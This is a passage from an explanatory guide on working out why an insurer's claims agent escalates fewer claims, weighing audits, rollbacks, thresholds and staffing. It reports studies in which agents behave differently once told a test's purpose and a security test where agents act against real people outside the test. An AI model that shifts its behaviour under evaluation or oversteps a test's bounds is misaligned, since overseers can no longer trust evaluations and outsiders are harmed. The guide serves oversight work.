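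Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable live use. Telling the agents only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and the correct purpose moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A claims agent might therefore escalate more than usual if it believes a replay is testing its caution, and less if it believes the replay is testing its efficiency.

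Replays of real cases are harder for a model to recognise as tests than scenarios that someone has written. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort sessions into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test sessions as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was no more than 2.6 times the rate for real ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists these replays alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, so OpenAI doesn't rely on them alone.

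The insurer can avoid the problem by letting the old version handle a random 5% of live claims. Both versions then handle real claims instead of test cases, and random assignment gives them the same mix of work. This method is slow, however. If the old version handles 500 claims a week, a three-point difference in escalation rates is only two standard errors after one week and takes about a month to reach four.

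### Matching the evidence to a cause

The table lists the usual signs of each cause of a falling rate. "Replay" means running the same past claims through both the old and new set-ups.

| Cause | Timing | Claims affected | Miss rate | Precision | Replay | Reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different counting | Date of a logging change | All | Same | Same | No difference | Same |
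| Easier cases | Season, new product or new customers | Fewer hard claims, same rate within each type | Falls | Falls | No difference | Less work |
| Agent decides more claims correctly | Release | Those that need the new skill | Falls | Often falls | New version agrees with handlers on claims it stops escalating | Less work |
| Better discrimination | Release or new tool | Those escalated needlessly before | Falls | Rises | New version stops escalating claims that handlers approved unchanged | Fewer routine approvals |
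| Overconfidence or a lower threshold | Release or settings change | Borderline claims of every type | Rises | Rises | New set-up keeps borderline claims | Fewer borderline claims |
| Confidence in wrong answers | Release, or a new kind of claim | Often a few types | Rises most | Falls | New version keeps claims that handlers corrected | No clear sign |
| Targets or other incentives | Gradual, or before deadlines | Often just inside a limit | Rises | Varies | Old prompt or settings restore the rate | No clear sign |
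| Overloaded reviewers | After a rise in volume | All, if staff lower the threshold | Rises | Recorded figure can be too low | Old threshold restores the rate | Short reviews, approvals reversed on a second reading |

No single column identifies the cause. A release date and a higher miss rate each fit four of the rows. The agent can also become confident in wrong answers without a release, if a storm brings damage it hasn't seen. Replaying older claims would then show no difference between versions, because the old version would make the same mistakes.

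Two causes can also occur together. Suppose 800 claims need a human instead of 1,000, and the agent's sensitivity falls from 80% to 65%. The agent escalates 520 of the 800, along with 380 claims it could have handled, so the rate is again 9%. Precision is 58%, and the 400 audited claims should contain about 12 misses. Those figures don't fit any of the three original explanations well.

The insurer can still estimate how much each cause contributed. If the agent had treated the new mix of claims as it used to, it would have escalated 80% of the 800 and 4.4% of the other 9,200, or about 1,050. Easier claims therefore account for about 150 of the 300 missing escalations, and the change in the agent accounts for the rest. This split is uncertain because the sample is small. With 12 misses in 400, sensitivity could be anywhere from 52% to 79%, so the insurer should audit more claims before attributing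 any of the drop to the agent.

### Choosing a response

Widening the audit is justified as soon as the insurer has ruled out chance and a change in counting. Reviewing 400 claims at $20 each costs $8,000, while under-escalation on the scale of the example adds 250 errors a week, which cost $20,000. Handlers who audit claims before payment can also correct the mistakes they find.

If the mistakes are concentrated in one type of claim, the insurer can return that type to human review. A review costs a quarter as much as an error, so reviewing a whole group pays only if more than 25% of its claims are wrong. In the weighted audit, only 12% of theft claims are wrong, so reviewing all 1,100 would cost $22,000 and prevent 132 errors worth about $10,600. But if the audit showed that 80 of those errors were among 200 theft claims on which the agent was less than 85% confident, reviewing only those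 200 would cost $4,000 and prevent $6,400 in errors.

Some harms don't belong in this calculation. Abbas and colleagues separate failures that can be given a defensible price from failures that people can only rank by severity, and they set a maximum probability for the second group. A wrongly refused claim that leaves a family without a habitable home may belong in that group. The insurer could then require a person to approve every such refusal, even where the calculation would not justify it.

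Rolling back to the old version is justified when the fall in escalations began with a release and a replay shows that the new version no longer escalates claims that handlers used to correct. If the problem is under-escalation, a rollback adds $6,000 a week in reviews and prevents $20,000 in errors. If the new version is instead better at telling which claims need review, a rollback wastes $6,000 a week on reviews and causes another $4,000 in errors. If the claims have become easier and the agent hasn't changed, a rollback has no effect.

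Raising the threshold works when the agent still ranks claims well but is overconfident about all of them. In that case, the audited mistakes cluster just above the threshold. If the agent overstates its chances of being right by 10 points, a threshold of 85% restores the old behaviour. If the agent instead gets 5% of claims wrong at every level of confidence, each 100 extra escalations cost $2,000 and prevent five errors worth $400 in total. The insurer then needs a better agent or a rule based on the type of claim.

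A company needs more staff when reviews have become hurried or the queue is growing. It may also need them to carry out the other responses. After a rollback, for example, 1,200 escalations take 120 of the handlers' 140 hours. A weekly audit of 400 claims takes another 40, leaving the insurer 20 hours short. Without more staff, it would have to halve the audit or hurry the reviews.

If replaying claims with and without the target shows that the target lowers the rate, the insurer should change the target. It could replace its limit on escalations with a limit on missed claims, for instance by investigating whenever a weekly audit of 400 claims finds 16 or more misses. At the old miss rate, chance alone would trigger an investigation less than once in 40 weeks, while the under-escalation in the example would trigger one in about five weeks out of six. If the fall has a harmless cause, the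 insurer should leave the agent alone and record 9% as the new baseline, along with the reason.

Where possible, the insurer should make one of these changes at a time. If it rolls back the model and raises the threshold on the same day, it won't know which change worked.

### Acting before the cause is known

Waiting also costs money. Each week of under-escalation costs the insurer $14,000 more than a rollback would, while an unnecessary rollback of a better version costs $10,000 a week. A rollback is therefore cheaper on average as long as under-escalation is at least 71% as likely as better discrimination. Few operators will know these figures exactly, but rough estimates are enough to show which mistake is worse.

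Acting before the first audit result arrives is easiest to justify when errors are severe or hard to reverse and the precaution is easy to undo. The insurer can hold large theft payments for two days while handlers check a sample, then make the payments if they find nothing wrong. Such a hold is justified when the escalation rate falls suddenly right after a release, among claims where mistakes do lasting harm. It usually isn't justified for a slow drift among small claims whose errors are easy to correct.

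AISI took this approach after agents in one of its security tests acted against real people outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused only its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI reported the incident in August and was able to resume most evaluations by October. An insurer that suspends its agent's work on one type of claim can likewise decide at the start what evidence would end the suspension. For example, it could require an audit of 300 claims of that type that finds no misses, which would put the miss rate below about 1%.
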